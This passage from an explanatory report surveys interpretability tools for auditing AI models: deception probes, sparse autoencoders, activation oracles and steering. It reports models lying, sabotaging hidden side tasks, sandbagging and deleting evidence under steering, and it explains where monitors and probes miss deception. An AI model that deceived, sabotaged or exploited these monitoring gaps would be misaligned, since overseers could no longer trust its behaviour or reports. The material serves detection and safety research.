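A related comparison keeps the explanation method fixed and retrains the model. *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management* (2025) trained 100 models to predict credit-card default, identical except for the random seed that sets their starting weights, and compared how SHAP ranked each input across them. If the ranking varies a lot, the reason a customer receives depends partly on chance. Even then, SHAP may be explaining each model faithfully, because two models with similar accuracy can rely on different inputs.

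Attribution methods can also be misled, so a reasonable-looking explanation does not prove that a model is sound.

Using a model that people can read directly avoids many of these problems in credit scoring. Ramachandram and colleagues recommend such a model whenever it performs well enough, and consider rule-based models well suited to financial risk scoring.

### Checking it with people

An explanation can pass every check above and still be useless to a loan officer. The most informative test is probably whether it helps people predict the model's decisions. Testers show two groups the same applications and decisions, give only one group the attributions, and ask both to predict what the model will do with new or altered applications. If the explanations help, the group with the attributions should get more predictions right.

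This avoids the problem with asking people whether they like an explanation, because a prediction has a right answer. *Characterising and Testing the Trustworthiness of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Adel, McCrory and colleagues, 2025), a report from the UK's National Physical Laboratory, points out that one clinician may find an explanation sound and another may find it unacceptable. In the loan example, someone who sees "debt: 0" would naturally predict that a different debt figure would leave the result unchanged. That prediction would be wrong for at least some figures, because the average output over other people's debts is 0.50 instead of 0.60.

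Lundberg and Lee reported from user studies that SHAP matched human intuition better than several earlier methods, but matching intuition is not the same as helping people predict what the model will do. In AIhub's *Are model explanations useful in practice?* (2023), researchers reviewed their own work and concluded that popular general-purpose methods did not improve people's performance on the real tasks that had motivated those methods. They also said that studies of real tasks were slow to run, which may help explain why there are so few.

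In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) tried to count the explainable AI papers that included a human evaluation. Working with a librarian at MIT Lincoln Laboratory, they found 18,254 papers on explainable AI in Scopus, a large research database. Only 253 had terms such as "user interview" or "human feedback" in their titles or abstracts, and the team read those by hand. Of these, 128 had a human evaluation, or 0.7% of all the papers, while 109 had none and 16 were off topic. The laboratory's news item, *Study finds explainable AI often isn't tested on humans*, gives the number as 126, which also rounds to 0.7%. Suh says there that she had expected 30% or 40%.

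The true share is probably higher than 0.7%. Suh and colleagues did not read the other 18,001 papers, some of which may report a human study without using any of the search terms in the title or abstract. They argue that even a tenfold error would raise the figure only to 7%. But they also cite Nauta and colleagues, who surveyed 300 papers from leading AI conferences and found that one in five had tested with real users. That survey covered a narrower set of papers, so the figures are not directly comparable. On either estimate, most explanation methods reach practitioners without evidence that they help anyone.

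Some of the 128 studies were also weak evidence. Thirteen did not report how many people took part, and many recruited students to stand in for doctors or pilots. Some simply asked participants whether they thought the method was explainable. Few medical studies examine the decisions that explanations are supposed to improve. *Artificial Intelligence Models for Mortality and Outcome Prediction*, a review of models for intensive-care patients with sepsis, found 64 studies that reported explanation methods. These studies usually ranked inputs for the whole model rather than explaining the prediction for one patient, and few linked the results to treatment decisions or to what clinicians did.

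### Why long outputs are harder

SHAP and LIME work best on a model with a few dozen inputs and one number as its output. Financial firms are moving away from such models. Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026) reports that generative AI made up 56% of reported systems in the 2026 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority. In the 2024 survey, general-purpose "foundation models" made up 17% of reported uses. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) warns that the respondents and the questions changed between the two surveys, so the figures give only a rough idea of the increase.

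Suppose a language model reads a 1,000-token loan application and writes a 300-token assessment. Attribution divides a single number among the inputs, but the model produces a probability for each token it writes. Attributing every output token to every input token would give 300,000 numbers, many of them about grammar. An analyst could use the probability of the whole assessment, but that also depends on wording. The model may assign very different probabilities to "her debts are high" and "she owes too much", even though they give the same reason.

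The model's own text causes a further problem, because each token it writes becomes part of the input for the next. Suppose the assessment ends with "Debts exceed the limit. Refuse." The word "refuse" may get most of its attribution from the sentence before it. That attribution could be accurate without showing what in the application led the model to write that sentence.

Hiding parts of a text is also riskier than hiding a number in a table. If a tester removes "not" from "has not missed a payment", the application now describes someone who has missed one. A language model can also give different answers to the same prompt, so a change after an edit may be due to chance. In the Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026), members of a group of industry and regulatory experts listed variable and unpredictable outputs among the features that make existing checks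 on model risk hard to apply.

Some firms have concluded from such difficulties that the traditional emphasis on how inputs map to outputs is not tenable or fully effective for increasingly complex models. The Bank of England's *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026) reports this view from participants, several of whom wanted more testing and monitoring of outcomes instead. That is reasonable for a chatbot that answers general questions, but it would not be enough for loan decisions, because good average outcomes do not explain why a particular applicant was refused.

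Attribution can still help if the output is short. The bank could ask its rented model for only "approve" or "refuse", and treat the application as eight fields, such as income, debts and employment history, instead of 1,000 tokens. Eight fields have 256 subsets, so the bank could test them all. Running each subset 20 times, to average out chance and vary the filled-in values, would take 5,120 runs per applicant. That is a lot for every customer but manageable for a sample before launch, and it requires only black-box access.

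The bank could then compare the attributions with the reasons the model writes in a full assessment. Any differences would show the bank which fields to edit first. It should also check that the short and long versions of the prompt lead to the same decisions, since otherwise it would be explaining a decision the model does not make in normal use.

For longer documents, testers can hide one paragraph at a time and see which passages the model's answer depends on. In Help Net Security's *AI got it wrong with high confidence. Now what?*, the data scientist Christian Debes says the equivalent question for language models is which input tokens led to the decision. With this information, a loan officer knows where to look in the file, but not how the model used those passages or whether it recognised that the application was a test. To check for that, testers have to examine the model's activations.

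## Reading a language model's internal states with probes and sparse autoencoders

Anyone with white-box access can record a model's activations. It is harder to turn those thousands of numbers per token into a claim that someone can check, such as that the model recognised a prompt as a test. A probe does this for one concept that the tester picks in advance. A sparse autoencoder splits each activation into many smaller parts without a target concept, and people then try to label the parts. Newer tools describe activations in words without the labelling step.

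### How a probe works

The direction that Heidari and colleagues computed from 16 pairs of prompts is already a simple probe. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) uses the term "mass-mean probe" for a direction of this kind with a threshold on the score. Most researchers instead fit a logistic regression to labelled examples:

p = σ(w · h + b),  σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

Here h is the activation at one layer, w holds one weight for each number in h, b is a constant, and p is the estimated probability that the concept is present. Training chooses w and b to minimise

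L = −(1/N) Σ [ yᵢ log pᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − pᵢ) ] + λ‖w‖²

where yᵢ is 1 if example i has the concept and 0 if it doesn't. The last term discourages large weights, which helps because an activation often contains more numbers than there are examples. With two numbers per activation, w = (2, −1) and b = −1, an activation of (1.5, 0.5) gives p = 0.82 and one of (0.5, 1) gives p = 0.27. The language model itself does not change.

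Good labels are hard to get for deception, since models rarely deceive anyone spontaneously. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, worked around this in a 2025 study by labelling the instruction that came before a statement. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, describe the recipe:

1. Take a simple statement, such as one about the blue whale being the largest mammal.
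2. Insert it as the model's reply twice, once after an instruction to pretend to be an honest person and once after an instruction to pretend to be a deceptive one.
3. Leave out the last five tokens, so that the text stops at "The blue whale is the" and is not yet true or false.
4. Record the activations at the remaining tokens and train the probe to predict which instruction came first.

The replies are identical, so the probe has to rely on how the instruction changed the activations. The tester scores a new response by averaging over its tokens.

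The labels used to train a probe are a better guide to what it detects than the probe's name. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) points out that several published "deception" probes effectively learned to detect lies. Such a probe might miss a model that misleads people with true statements.

The tester also has to pick a layer, usually by training probes at several layers and comparing them on held-out examples. Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes on Google's Gemma 2 9B to see which choices matter. The choice of instruction pair explained 70.6% of the variation in performance, compared with 2.7% for the layer and 2.5% for the set of facts. On Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, the instruction pair explained 71.0%. The Gemma comparison covered only three layers, all fairly deep in the model, so it doesn't show that a probe would work at any layer.

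Finally, the tester needs a threshold. A common method is to score ordinary conversations that involve no deception and choose the value that only 1% of them exceed. The false-alarm rate is then 1% for conversations like those, but it may differ for others.

### How well deception probes detect lies

Apollo Research tested its probe on Llama 3.3 70B in scenarios such as concealing insider trading and deliberately doing badly on safety evaluations. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) gives the probe's AUROC as 0.96 to 0.999. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, cites a detection rate of at least 96% with 1% false alarms.

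When Cooney and colleagues repeated the work, they could reproduce the 96% detection rate on the role-playing dataset only by copying an apparent discrepancy in the released code. The code set the threshold from individual token scores pooled across all the ordinary conversations, whereas the described method first averaged the scores within each response. With the threshold set as described, detection fell to 73.2%. The probe still ranked responses as well as before, because AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold. But a laboratory relying on the 96% figure would have expected to miss one lie in 25 and would have missed more than one in four.

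The same recipe also transfers unevenly to other kinds of deception. Across ten datasets on Gemma 2 9B, Natarajan and colleagues measured an average AUROC of 0.689. On one set of questions, in which models lied under pressure about facts they knew, the AUROC was 0.374, which is worse than guessing. Natarajan and colleagues raised the average to 0.797 by matching the instructions to the type of deception, but they picked the best probe for each dataset after seeing the results.

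Probes trained on part of each dataset and tested on the rest scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten. The activations therefore contained information that separated honest from deceptive responses, but the general-purpose probe mostly missed it. However, these near-perfect scores may partly reflect quirks of each dataset rather than deception.

Probes seem to generalise better when trained on more varied data. Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, found that probes on the Gemma 3 models failed on unfamiliar writing styles. Adding varied styles to the training data raised the average AUROC on unseen styles to about 0.98.

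*Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026), a much larger study by the research organisation FAR.AI, provides the strongest evidence so far. The researchers built a dataset of 163,016 transcripts and trained probes on up to 152,980 of them. Half of the transcripts in the dataset contained a "knowing falsehood", which usually meant that the model contradicted something in the transcript, such as the result of a tool it had just used. The researchers could therefore label each example without guessing what the model believed.

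The probes read six layers instead of one, and the more complex ones also combined information across tokens. After each step of a task, the researchers appended a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and filled in the model's answer, once as "Yes" and once as "No". The suspicion score for that step was the difference between the scores for the two answers.

The main test used AI agents doing office and programming tasks, and some of the agents were also told to carry out a hidden second task. The best probes reached an AUROC of 98.7% on the SHADE-Arena task set and 98.0% on BashArena, while the best language models that read the agents' actions as text reached 97.7% and 97.6%. The gap was wider at a strict threshold. At a false alarm rate of 1% on Qwen3.5-397B, the best probe flagged 25 to 28 percentage points more of the steps after the sabotage began than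 a monitor built on Kimi K3 did. The probes also cost far less to run.

The comparison favours the probes in some respects. The text monitors could not see the agents' chains of thought, and commercial models did badly as monitors partly because their providers blocked many of the requests. The researchers set each threshold using the honest steps of the test itself, which guaranteed the 1% rate, whereas a developer would have to set the threshold beforehand. The agents were also following instructions to sabotage the task, which may look different inside a model from deception it arrives at by itself.

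The probes produced one result that a text monitor could not match by reading a single transcript. Chinese-developed models often make false statements about politically sensitive topics. On 90 questions about such topics, the probes separated false answers from truthful ones with an AUROC of at least 98% on every model except the smallest. A text monitor with the same training as these models might not flag the false answers.

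### What a probe's score means

A high score shows that an activation resembles the ones labelled deceptive during training, which can happen even when the model isn't being deceptive. Natarajan and colleagues cite earlier work in which such probes flagged fiction and role-play. *The Truth Was Never Gone* describes a subtler problem with probes trained only on cases where the model is supposed to answer truthfully. In those cases the true answer is also the answer the task calls for, so the probe could have learned to track either one. The two answers differ only when the task calls for a lie.

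A probe can correctly detect a concept that had no effect on the model's output. A probe trained with logistic regression uses any direction in the activations that predicts the label, whether or not the model's later layers use it. If a loan application mentions that the applicant was once a victim of fraud, a probe for fraud may give a high score even though the model's recommendation would be the same without that sentence. To determine whether the concept affected the recommendation, testers have to change the activation and see whether the recommendation changes.

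A low probe score is even weaker evidence. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained a model to steer enterprise customers towards a fictional cloud provider and to deny doing so. When the system prompt identified the user as an enterprise customer, their probe caught 94% of the false denials, with a 2% false-alarm rate. It caught only 2%, no better than chance, when the prompt placed the user on the free tier. The researchers suggest that in the free-tier case the model may not, in any useful sense, believe that it has the hidden goal.

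They conclude that ambitious audits before release must wait until such personas are better understood, because a tester might never trigger the one that matters. Cooney and colleagues think lie detectors could plausibly be one auditing tool among several, but that current ones cannot support a confident claim that a model lacks some hidden goal. An Apollo-style probe's performance fell almost to chance on models that they had trained to lie.

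### When deception is rare

A probe that is right nearly all the time can still produce mostly false alarms. Suppose a laboratory scores 10,000 transcripts, of which 10 are deceptive. Its probe catches 95% of deceptive transcripts and wrongly flags 1% of honest ones. It will flag 9.5 deceptive transcripts on average and 99.9 of the 9,990 honest ones. That makes about 109 flags, of which 9 or 10 are real. In general, if a share r of transcripts is deceptive, the detection rate is s and the false-alarm rate is f, the chance that a flagged transcript is deceptive is

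P = s·r / [ s·r + f·(1 − r) ]

With r = 0.001, s = 0.95 and f = 0.01, this is 8.7%.

AUROC can hide the severity of this problem because it averages over every possible threshold, while a laboratory has to use a strict one. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a probe for falsified claims had an AUROC of 0.979 on recordings of AI agents at work. At a false alarm rate of 2%, it caught 56.8% of the deceptive recordings, and at 1% it caught only 18.9%. The table applies several of these rates to the same 10,000 transcripts, assuming for simplicity that they all hold for whole transcripts.

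| Detection and false-alarm rates | Flags | Real | Share real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% and 1% | 109 | 9.5 | 8.7% |
| 73.2% and 1% (corrected figure from Cooney and colleagues) | 107 | 7.3 | 6.8% |
| 56.8% and 2% (*AgentDecept*) | 205 | 5.7 | 2.8% |
| 18.9% and 1% (*AgentDecept*) | 102 | 1.9 | 1.9% |
| 95% and 0.1% | 19 | 9.5 | 49% |

Cutting false alarms raises the share of alarms that are real far more than catching the last few lies does. In the first row, catching every lie would still leave that share at about 9%, while a tenfold cut in false alarms would bring it to nearly half.

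The first probe is still useful, because reading the 109 flagged transcripts is much less work than reading all 10,000 and should turn up nearly all the deceptive ones. But the laboratory can't tell from the number of flags alone whether any transcripts were deceptive. If none were, it would still expect 100 flags, and chance would typically move that number by about 10, so a count of 109 is consistent with ten deceptive transcripts or with none.

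Long tasks make false alarms more likely if the probe scores every step. At a 1% false alarm rate per step, a 50-step task in which the model behaves honestly has about a 39% chance of at least one false alarm, if errors are independent. Hollinsworth and colleagues had this problem with their longer tasks and reduced it by asking more specifically about "a hidden side task". That worked because they knew what kind of misbehaviour to ask about.

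### Sparse autoencoders

A tester who does not know what to look for cannot label examples of it. A sparse autoencoder avoids the need for labels by learning a large set of directions, called features, such that a few of them are enough to rebuild almost any activation. It is a small network with two parts, trained on activations from a large amount of text. The encoder converts an activation h into a list of feature values z, and the decoder converts z back into an approximation ĥ:

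z = ReLU(Wₑh + bₑ)

ĥ = W_d z + b_d

L = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ zⱼ

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The list z is usually many times longer than h, and each column of W_d is the direction of one feature. Training adjusts both parts to reduce the loss L, which is the reconstruction error plus a sparsity penalty. The penalty grows with the feature values and pushes most of them to zero. Designers usually fix the length of each direction at one, because otherwise training could lower the penalty by shrinking the values and lengthening the directions to compensate.

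Suppose an activation is (4, 3) and the features include the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.8, 0.6). The network can rebuild the activation exactly as 4 × (1, 0) + 3 × (0, 1), with a penalty of 7λ, or as 5 × (0.8, 0.6), with a penalty of 5λ, so training favours the single feature. The penalty also makes the reconstruction slightly worse, because with λ = 1 the loss is lowest when the feature's value is 4.5 instead of 5. A larger λ gives fewer active features, which are easier to read, but loses more of the activation.

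The features come without names. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) notes that people label them afterwards by inspection. The usual method, described in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), is to look at the examples on which a feature has its highest values. If these all concern contracts, for example, the label might be "legal language". A careful labeller would also check passages with middling values, because a feature whose highest-value examples all fit the label can still respond to unrelated text at lower values.

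An investigator can then use the tool to narrow down what to read in two ways. They can take an odd transcript and list the features with high values at the token where something went wrong. They can also search the feature labels for a worry such as deception and pull up the transcripts in which the matching features are active.

In 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team compared sparse autoencoders with simple linear probes for detecting harmful intent in users' prompts. The sparse autoencoders did worse. This is not very surprising, because a probe can use any direction that separates the labelled examples, while a detector built on a sparse autoencoder is limited to directions learned for reconstructing activations. The detector also loses any information that the reconstruction leaves out.

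Other researchers replied that sparse autoencoders help when the investigator does not know what to look for, and that a test with labelled examples could not show this. They seem right about when each method is useful. A laboratory should train a probe if it can collect examples of harmful prompts. When it only suspects that something is wrong with a model, a list of active features might suggest the problem, and the laboratory could then gather examples of it and train a probe.

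The reply also needs evidence. Orgad and colleagues complain that many interpretability papers lack rigorous comparisons with alternatives. For discovery, the obvious alternative is to have another language model read the same transcripts and list anything strange, which is cheap and requires no access to activations. Research on the method continues, and Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), a collection of preliminary notes, includes one on "turn-averaged" sparse autoencoders.

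If a feature labelled "deception" has a high value, the activation has something in common with those from the passages used to label the feature. That may be deception itself or only the topic of deception, as in a summary of a novel about a con artist. The autoencoder's training loss also doesn't include the model's output, so a feature can be useful for rebuilding activations even if later layers ignore it.

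A model may represent a concept even when no feature labelled for that concept is active. The autoencoder may never have learned a feature for it, or may have spread it over several features with unhelpful labels. The concept may also lie in the reconstruction error, the part of the activation that the features always leave out. A laboratory that searches the labels for "sabotage" and finds nothing therefore has only weak evidence that the model does not represent sabotage.

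### Tools that describe activations in words

An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, start with a copy of the model they want to examine. They write a prompt containing placeholder tokens and a question, such as "Is this a positive sentiment?". At an early layer of the copy, they add the recorded activation v to the placeholder's own activation h:

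h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖

The formula rescales v to the same length as h, so that activations from different layers are equally strong. The copy then answers in ordinary text. It is trained on about a million examples of three tasks: answering questions about a hidden system prompt, answering yes-or-no questions about a text, and predicting the words just before or after the recorded activations. For the small model Qwen3-8B, training took only 10 hours on one high-end chip.

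An activation oracle can appear to read a model's internal state when it is only answering from the prompt's text. Activations contain a lot of information about nearby text, so an oracle could reconstruct that text and answer from it, as any language model could. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) calls this text inversion and says it makes oracles hard to evaluate.

To rule out the possibility that the oracle was only reading answers from the prompt, Karvonen and colleagues trained models on invented biographies of 100 people. They recorded activations from a prompt that gave only a person's name, then asked the oracle for facts such as the person's favourite food. Because the prompt didn't contain these facts, a correct answer had to come from what the model had learned. Oracles for the three open models were right about 14% of the time, compared with about 5% without oracle training,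 and the one for Claude Haiku 3.5 was right 35% of the time. The oracles therefore recovered some hidden knowledge, but most of their answers were wrong, and they gave these wrong answers without any sign of doubt because their training hadn't taught them to express uncertainty.

The wording of the question can also matter. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) asked an oracle whether a model believed that it was "in evaluation or in deployment", then repeated the question with the options reversed in case the oracle favoured whichever came last. It compared the scores for the two words across both versions, at three depths in the model. This check takes little effort, and an oracle's yes-or-no answer is weak evidence without it.

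An oracle may fail to mention a concept even when the activation contains it. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) distinguishes between information that is present in an activation and information that the oracle can put into words. A tester can check for this gap by training a probe on the same activations. If the probe detects a concept that the oracle doesn't mention, the oracle has failed to report information that was present. Even a correct answer from the oracle describes only what the activation contains and doesn't show how the model used it.

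Anthropic's tool for reading evaluation awareness in Mythos Preview works without questions. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained two language models together. The first, the verbaliser, turns an activation into a description. The second, the reconstructor, sees only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. In the notation of *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the verbaliser AV turns activation z into text v, and the reconstructor AR returns ẑ = AR(v). Training rewards a small ‖z − ẑ‖². The usual score is the fraction of variance explained,

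FVE = 1 − Σ‖z − ẑ‖² / Σ‖z − z̄‖²

where z̄ is the average activation. A score of 1 means perfect reconstruction, and 0 means no better than always guessing the average.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* reports reconstruction scores of about 0.6 to 0.8 for three Claude models, but notes that the score compares activations and does not check whether the description's claims are true. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) measured the effect of this limitation using a surrogate model and 40 conversations. The true description scored higher than a description of some other activation in all 320 comparisons. It scored higher than a fluent version of itself with one to four false claims inserted only 56% to 64% of the time. A description can therefore identify its activation and still contain a false claim about it.

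A description can also help the reconstructor without telling a human reader anything new. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* tested a version that reads 12 neighbouring activations instead of one. Its descriptions copied an average of 11.2 consecutive tokens from the original text, compared with 2.8 for the standard version. A reconstructor given only the last 12 tokens of the text, with no description, scored 0.64, compared with about 0.8 for the tool. The paper found no sign that copying had made the descriptions less informative, but quoting the text can account for much of a high score.

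The tool's phrase about a safety evaluation in the darknet conversation was therefore a good lead but not proof. Anthropic could test it by looking for the same idea at neighbouring tokens, or by training a probe on other conversations and applying it to this one. The phrase's absence would have meant little, since a score of 0.6 to 0.8 leaves 20% to 40% of the variation undescribed.

### The Jacobian lens

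*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a 2026 paper on Anthropic's Claude models, takes a more mechanical approach. Its Jacobian lens does not use a second language model to write a description. It calculates which words an activation tends to make the model say, now or later. For each layer ℓ, the researchers measured how a small change in the activation there would change the final layer's activations at the same position and all later ones. They averaged this over a thousand prompts:

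J_ℓ = E[ ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t ],  t′ ≥ t

lens(h_ℓ) = softmax( W_U · norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ) )

The norm function rescales the activation, W_U (the model's matrix for final activations) turns it into a score for every token, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities, which gives a ranked list of words. Averaging over many prompts keeps the words that an activation generally makes the model more likely to output and removes effects specific to one prompt.

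The researchers checked the lens's lists by changing the activations they are read from. They asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. Just before the model answered, "Soccer" ranked high in the lens. When they swapped the soccer direction for the rugby direction in the activations, changing nothing else, the model answered "Rugby". Across 14 categories, such swaps put the new item among the model's five most likely answers in 88% of trials. Few other ways of reading activations have passed such a direct test. However, the test shows only that these directions control what the model reports.

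A word can appear in the lens without affecting what the model is writing. In one experiment, the model had to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting. When it was partway through writing "crookedly", the top word in the lens was "orange" across a range of layers.

The lens can also miss information that the model uses but doesn't have to name. In one example, the model read a passage whose next word had to be an adjective and correctly continued with one, but neither "adjective" nor "adj" appeared in the lens while it read. When the model was asked which part of speech would come next, adjective-related words appeared at three positions in the same passage. The part of an activation that the lens can describe never accounted for more than 10% of its variation. The lens also covers only concepts that fit in a single token, and is hard to read in roughly the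 first third of the layers.

In a release test, the lens could therefore miss a habit that the model follows without being ready to put it into words. It does better on things the model could report. During safety tests, words such as "fake" and "fictional" appeared in the lens. To investigate whether the model behaved well because of them, the researchers removed the directions for those words and ran the tests again.

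## Changing internal states to test what causes behaviour

Testers can intervene on a model by removing a direction from its activations and rerunning a test. The prompt and the weights stay the same, so if the behaviour changes, the removal caused the change. Finding a concept with a probe, a sparse autoencoder or a lens is weaker evidence that the concept affects behaviour, because a model can represent a concept without using it.

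Suppose a model refuses a harmful request, and a probe shows that its activations represent "this is a test". The probe's score doesn't show whether the model refused because of the apparent test or simply because the request was harmful. To investigate, a tester can suppress the representation and repeat the request. If the model then helps, it is more likely that the apparent test caused the refusal, whereas a second refusal makes it more likely that the model was responding to the harm.

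Interventions are a form of internal inspection. They require the tester to change activations as well as read them.

### Ablation, patching and steering

Ablation removes something from the activations. For a direction v̂ of length one, the tester replaces each activation h with

h′ = h − (h · v̂) v̂

which sets its score along the direction to zero and leaves the rest alone. In the earlier example with two numbers per activation, the direction pointed from tests towards real conversations. The opposite direction, towards tests, is (−0.6, 0.8), and the activation (2, 3) has a score of 1.2 along it. Ablation turns this activation into (2.72, 2.04), which has a score of 0.

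Setting the score to 0 is not always neutral. In that example, the average score along the test direction was −1.6 for real conversations and 3.4 for tests, so 0 is closer to the average for real conversations. Testers can instead use mean ablation, which sets the score to its average over many prompts, here 0.9.

Activation patching copies an activation from one run of the model into another. A tester could take a loan application that describes the applicant as employed and make a second version that says "unemployed". The steps are:

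1. Run the model on the first version and save its activations.
2. Run it on the second version, but at one layer and one token replace the activation with the saved one.
3. Measure how far the output moves towards the result for the first version.

If the model gives approval probabilities of 0.70 for the first version and 0.30 for the second, and patching raises the second to 0.60, that one activation accounts for (0.60 − 0.30) / (0.70 − 0.30), or 75%, of the difference. Repeating this at other layers and tokens shows where the model carries the information about employment. Because the model really produces the copied values, patching is less likely than ablation to create an activation unlike anything the model normally computes. But patching is slow, since testing every token of a 1,000-token application at every layer of a 60-layer model takes 60,000 runs. It can also miss information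 that the model stores in several places, because replacing one copy leaves the others.

Steering adds a scaled direction to the activations:

h′ = h + α s v̂

Here s is the average length of the activations at that layer, and α sets the strength. A positive α strengthens the concept and a negative one suppresses it. With s = 4 and α = −0.5, the activation (2, 3) becomes (3.2, 1.4), and its score along the test direction falls from 1.2 to −0.8. Steering shifts every activation by the same amount whatever its original score, so it can push the score past neutral and make a test look like a real conversation.

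It is hard to choose how strongly to change an internal state. A change that is too weak has no effect, and one that is too strong makes the model write nonsense. At strengths in between, the model may write fluently but reason badly, and a tester could mistake the resulting errors for its true behaviour.

The usual control is to steer along random directions with the same strength. If this also makes the model misbehave, at least part of the effect comes from disturbing the model rather than from the concept. Random features from a sparse autoencoder are probably a stricter control than random directions, because the model is more likely to use them.

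### Circuit tracing

Circuit tracing tries to follow the whole chain of causes behind one output. Researchers replace parts of the model with a substitute that is easier to interpret, built from sparse features, then calculate how much each active feature contributes to later features and to the output. They draw these contributions as a network called an attribution graph.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 describes a case from training in which the model calculated that the area of a triangle was 24 but kept writing 48, which the training data wrongly marked as correct. An attribution graph traced the answer to a feature for saying "48" that was already active while the model processed the problem. This supports the explanation that the model had memorised the wrong answer.

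The method is slow and often doesn't clearly explain the model's behaviour. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Anthropic, 2025) reports that attribution graphs gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts tried. A companion article, *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model*, says the work takes a person a few hours even for prompts of only tens of words. Newer tools may have reduced that time. Because the graph describes the substitute model, researchers still have to check it by ablating or steering features in the original.

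### How Anthropic suppresses evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness is a good subject for interventions because it could undermine every behavioural test. Anthropic first reported trying to suppress it in its *System Card* (2025) for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers steered against 14 directions, one at a time, at every token.

Four of the directions were differences between the activations for paired prompts. For one of these, which Anthropic calls "Testing vs. Conversation", one prompt told the model it was being tested in a simulated conversation with a user, and the other told it that it was having a conversation with a user. The other ten directions were features from a sparse autoencoder, with labels such as "Fake or suspicious content" and "Living in a simulation or dream". The researchers picked four of these ten because the features had become more active on tests of misbehaviour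 as training went on.

After suppressing a direction, the researchers repeated tests in which the model could take a misaligned action, meaning a harmful one that its developer doesn't intend. Some were "honeypots", invented scenarios that give the model a reason to misbehave and an apparent chance to get away with it. Others were automated audits, in which another AI model plays out a scenario with the model being tested and an AI model scores the transcript. For later models, Anthropic added tests for deceiving users, for flattery, and for "sandbagging", or deliberately underperforming, on a test of biology knowledge.

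The table shows what happened to misaligned behaviour in three successive models.

| Model | Scenarios that tempt the model | Automated audits | Random controls in the audits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) | Rose from 0% to at most 8–9% in one set and a few per cent in another; stayed at 0% in a third | Rose with several directions | Well below the strongest effects |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Rose slightly for blackmail; unchanged in two other sets | Rose modestly | Similar but weaker effects |
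| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Stayed near zero in all three sets | Rose moderately with one of four directions | Much smaller effects |

### Claude Sonnet 4.5

The figure of 8–9% comes from 100 honeypot prompts. Without steering, Sonnet 4.5's responses to over 80% of them mentioned that it might be in a test, and it never took a misaligned action. Suppressing any of the 14 directions made these mentions much less frequent. For most directions, suppression led to misaligned actions on 1–5% of prompts or on none, so the highest figure overstates the typical effect.

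Ten random features of the same strength as the chosen ones produced no misaligned actions in up to 1,000 responses, so the strength of the disturbance alone is unlikely to explain the chosen features' effect. This evidence is a little weaker than that many separate prompts would give, because all the responses came from the same 100 prompts. Even with the most effective steering direction, Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved less often than its predecessor, Sonnet 4, which did so on about 11% of these prompts without steering.

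The other scenarios were less informative. In 50 scenarios about sabotaging research, Sonnet 4.5 always said that it might be in a test and never misbehaved, whereas Sonnet 4 misbehaved over 40% of the time. Suppression led Sonnet 4.5 to take one or a few misaligned actions, too few to estimate the size of the effect well. In a set about financial crimes, Sonnet 4.5 mentioned tests only 10% of the time, and suppression never made it misbehave.

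In one honeypot, the model has been passing a company's confidential techniques to students and can delete the evidence before a compliance scan. It normally refuses, without mentioning a test. When researchers suppressed the "Testing vs. Conversation" direction, the model did its routine tasks and then deleted the files. Anthropic takes this as a sign that unstated awareness of being tested may have contributed to the original refusal. But the steered model also skipped the reasoning about deletion that usually accompanies such behaviour, so the steering may have impaired its reasoning instead.

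Steering shows that a direction can affect behaviour, but not how much it matters when the model runs normally. To test this, Anthropic ran an earlier version of Sonnet 4.5, saved partway through training, ten times on each of the 100 honeypots. Among responses that did not mention a test, the activity of four awareness-related features was only slightly better than chance at predicting which were misaligned, so these features explain a small part of the natural variation in behaviour.

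The earlier version mentioned tests less often and sometimes misbehaved without steering. Suppressing evaluation awareness also increased its misaligned actions more than it did the final version's. In some cases, its rate of misaligned actions exceeded Sonnet 4's. Anthropic concludes that evaluation awareness probably explains some of the improvement during training, and that the rest came from better behaviour that did not depend on recognising tests.

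Outside observers differed in how much weight they gave awareness. Fortune (2025) reported that Apollo Research, which tested the model before release, could not rule out that awareness was partly responsible for the model's low rates of deception. The blogger thezvi argued in *Claude Sonnet 4.5* that awareness was not the main cause, because the model also improved in situations that could just as easily have come up in ordinary use. These views are compatible, and the results from the earlier version support both.

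Anthropic also points out that recognising a test might remind the model of its ethical principles, without any intent to deceive. That would be less worrying than a plan to pass the test and misbehave later, but in both cases the test results would overstate how well the model behaves in ordinary use.

### Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6

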